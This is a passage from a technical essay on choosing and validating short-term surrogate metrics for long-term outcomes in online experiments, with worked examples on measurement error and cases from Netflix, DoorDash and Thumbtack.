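The experts were wary of elaborate indices because people want to know why an index moved, and they stop trusting it if nobody can explain it. Indices can also look more precise than they are. Predicted outcomes vary less between people than real ones, which narrows the confidence interval, and the interval doesn't account for the chance that surrogacy is false.

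A firm can learn how a surrogate relates to the outcome by comparing people or by comparing experiments. Comparing people is easy because logs contain millions of them, but active people tend to stay active for reasons that a product change would not create. *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) explains that such hidden causes make a surrogate index overstate long-term effects. A treatment can even raise short-term engagement while lowering retention, an example of the surrogate paradox. *The Proximal Surrogate Index* (2026) proposes a version of the index for data with hidden causes.

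The workshop's participants preferred to compare experiments to see whether the treatments that raised the surrogate most also raised the outcome most. This relation comes from random assignment. But an analyst needs at least as many long experiments as the index has measures, and few firms have enough of the right kind.

Even with hundreds of experiments, a simple regression of long-term effects on short-term effects is biased. If one group has more enthusiastic users by chance, its early clicks and later retention will both be too high. Sigerson and colleagues call this correlated measurement error. An analyst can see it by reshuffling users between groups, which removes any true effects but leaves the estimated effects on the two metrics strongly related.

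Let v be the variance of the true effects on clicks across experiments, and e the variance of the chance errors in estimating them. If b is the true slope between effects on clicks and effects on retention, and u is the slope between their chance errors, the regression gives

(b × v + u × e) / (v + e).

Suppose treatments that raise clicks lower retention (b = −0.5), but people who click more stay longer (u = 0.8). If the errors have three times the variance of the true effects, the regression gives a slope of 0.475. The firm would wrongly conclude that treatments that raise clicks also improve retention.

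Bigger experiments are the most direct remedy. With ten times as many users in each, the slope in this example falls to −0.2, which at least has the right sign. An analyst who can't get more users could keep only the measures with little noise, but might drop an important one. They could instead keep only the experiments with the strongest effects, but might then learn a relation that holds only for extreme changes. An analyst can also estimate the errors and subtract their contribution, as Netflix does.

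Another remedy is to split each experiment's users at random into two halves, then relate the effect on clicks in one half to the effect on retention in the other. The halves have separate chance errors, so the false relation disappears. In the example, the slope would be −0.07, which is still closer to zero than the true slope because of noise in the clicks.

The remaining remedy is to choose between launch rules by their results, without learning the true slope. *Evaluating Decision Rules Across Many Weak Experiments* (2025) describes how Netflix applied several rules to 123 past tests and estimated the total long-term gain from the launches each rule would have recommended. Netflix used cross-validation to select launches and score them on separate data. The results favoured a new combination of short-term metrics over the existing one. Netflix adopted the new combination and had computed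 it for 257 tests by the time of the paper.

### Pooling a firm's past experiments

Hartog, Lei and colleagues (2026), in *Many Hands Make Light Work*, treat each past experiment as a single data point. Their method finds the past experiments whose early daily effects followed the course most similar to the new experiment's, and fits a regression to those alone. The regression predicts the new experiment's long-term effect directly. The firm needs to store only the daily difference between each experiment's groups, not individual users' records.

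Predicting effects instead of outcomes avoids the common error of treating a change in both groups' outcomes as a change in the effect. Suppose orders in both groups halve after a holiday, while a new layout keeps adding 0.02 orders per person per day. A model fitted to the number of orders learns that later values are half of earlier ones, so it predicts an effect of 0.01 instead of 0.02. A model fitted to past effects should avoid this error. It also works for treatments that continue after the measurement window, provided the treatments in the past experiments continued too.

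Hartog and colleagues tested the method on 196 experiments at the delivery company DoorDash, predicting the effect on day 55 from the effects on days 6 to 19. They used earlier experiments to predict each next set of 50. The method had smaller errors than two others that predict each group's outcomes and then take the difference. Hartog and colleagues had no user-level data, so they couldn't compare the method with an ordinary surrogate index.

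The DoorDash data also contain evidence against the index's assumptions. Treatment effects changed over time differently from the outcomes themselves, which shouldn't happen if surrogacy and comparability both hold and the relations are linear. In about 77% of roughly 1,000 comparisons, the relation between early and late effects differed significantly between the 50 most similar experiments and the rest. Sigerson and colleagues similarly warned, from experience, that an index learned from notification tests could be very misleading for ranking tests.

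Matching works only if the firm has kept similar experiments running. For always D, the most useful past experiments would have begun with a large loss and then recovered, but the pool may contain none because teams usually stop such tests early.

### Rewards that favour the wrong version

A surrogate can predict the outcome well for individuals and still rank treatments backwards. Lee and colleagues demonstrate this with simulated push notifications, in which they gave the message with the worst long-term results the biggest boost to a fast reward. The reward had a correlation of 0.77 with the long-term outcome across users, so it would have passed a routine check, but it ranked the messages in the opposite order (a rank correlation of −1). A policy that maximized the reward settled on the worst message and did 50% worse than choosing at random.

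Their remedy is to compute each message's average fast reward and average long-term outcome, and to reject the reward if the two averages clearly rank the messages in opposite orders. At Thumbtack, the same-day reward used to choose among five messages had a rank correlation of about −0.8 with the long-term outcome. The correlation became positive when the team measured the reward over a longer period. With only five messages, unrelated rankings would produce a correlation of −0.8 or lower about 7% of the time. In a later test, a one-day reward would again have favoured messages that ranked in the middle or at the bottom after 25 days, but the messages' true effects were too similar for this to be strong confirmation.

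How often a surrogate is available can matter as well as its direction. Lee and colleagues also simulated two rewards that favoured the same message, one available for every notification and the other for only a tenth of them. The two looked identical in an offline evaluation of the finished policies, but a system that learned as it went along did much better at first with the more frequent reward. A team that plans to train on a surrogate should therefore replay the log step by step as well as score the final policy.

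### Choosing, validating and retiring a surrogate

These results suggest the following procedure for a firm that wants to base launches on a surrogate.

1. Write down the long-term outcome, the date at which it counts and the kind of change the surrogate is for. If the change will be permanent, use past experiments in which the treatment continued, because ordinary logs describe what happens under the old policy.
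2. Start with the autosurrogate, reported week by week. Add another measure only if it can detect a change in users that the autosurrogate would miss. In the worked example, this could be the click rate on a few documentaries shown at random to every group.
3. Check the surrogate against at least a few long experiments of the same kind, including some with poor early results if the treatment isn't harming anyone. Compare the size of the effects as well as the launch decisions, and check that the surrogate ranks the treatments correctly. Look at newcomers and other groups separately. *PROXIMA* (2026) offers a method for scoring an existing surrogate and finding the segments of users for whom it fails.
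4. Base the margin for error on the surrogate's past mistakes, not on its standard error. If its predictions have typically missed the long-term effect by 0.3 points, a predicted gain of 0.2 points is weak evidence, even with a standard error of 0.05.
5. After each important launch, keep a small group on the old policy and compare the eventual effect with the prediction. Choose some less important launches at random for the same check, so that the record doesn't consist only of unusual changes.
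6. Watch for teams that learn to move the surrogate directly. Suppose people who are active on day 7 have been 30 percentage points more likely to be active on day 60. A team sends everyone a notification on day 7, which raises activity that day by 10 points, and the surrogate predicts a gain of 3 points on day 60. If the notification brings people back only for the day, the true gain is zero. Measuring activity on randomly chosen days would make this harder to do, even by accident.
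7. Stop using the surrogate when its predictions start to miss in one direction, when it ranks treatments backwards, or when the firm begins testing a different kind of change. A major launch is also a reason to refit it, since the users may no longer resemble the ones who supplied the data. After a long period of always D, nearly everyone in the worked example would click on 60% of documentaries whether or not they had clicked the week before, and the old rates of 0.323 and 0.213 would be useless.
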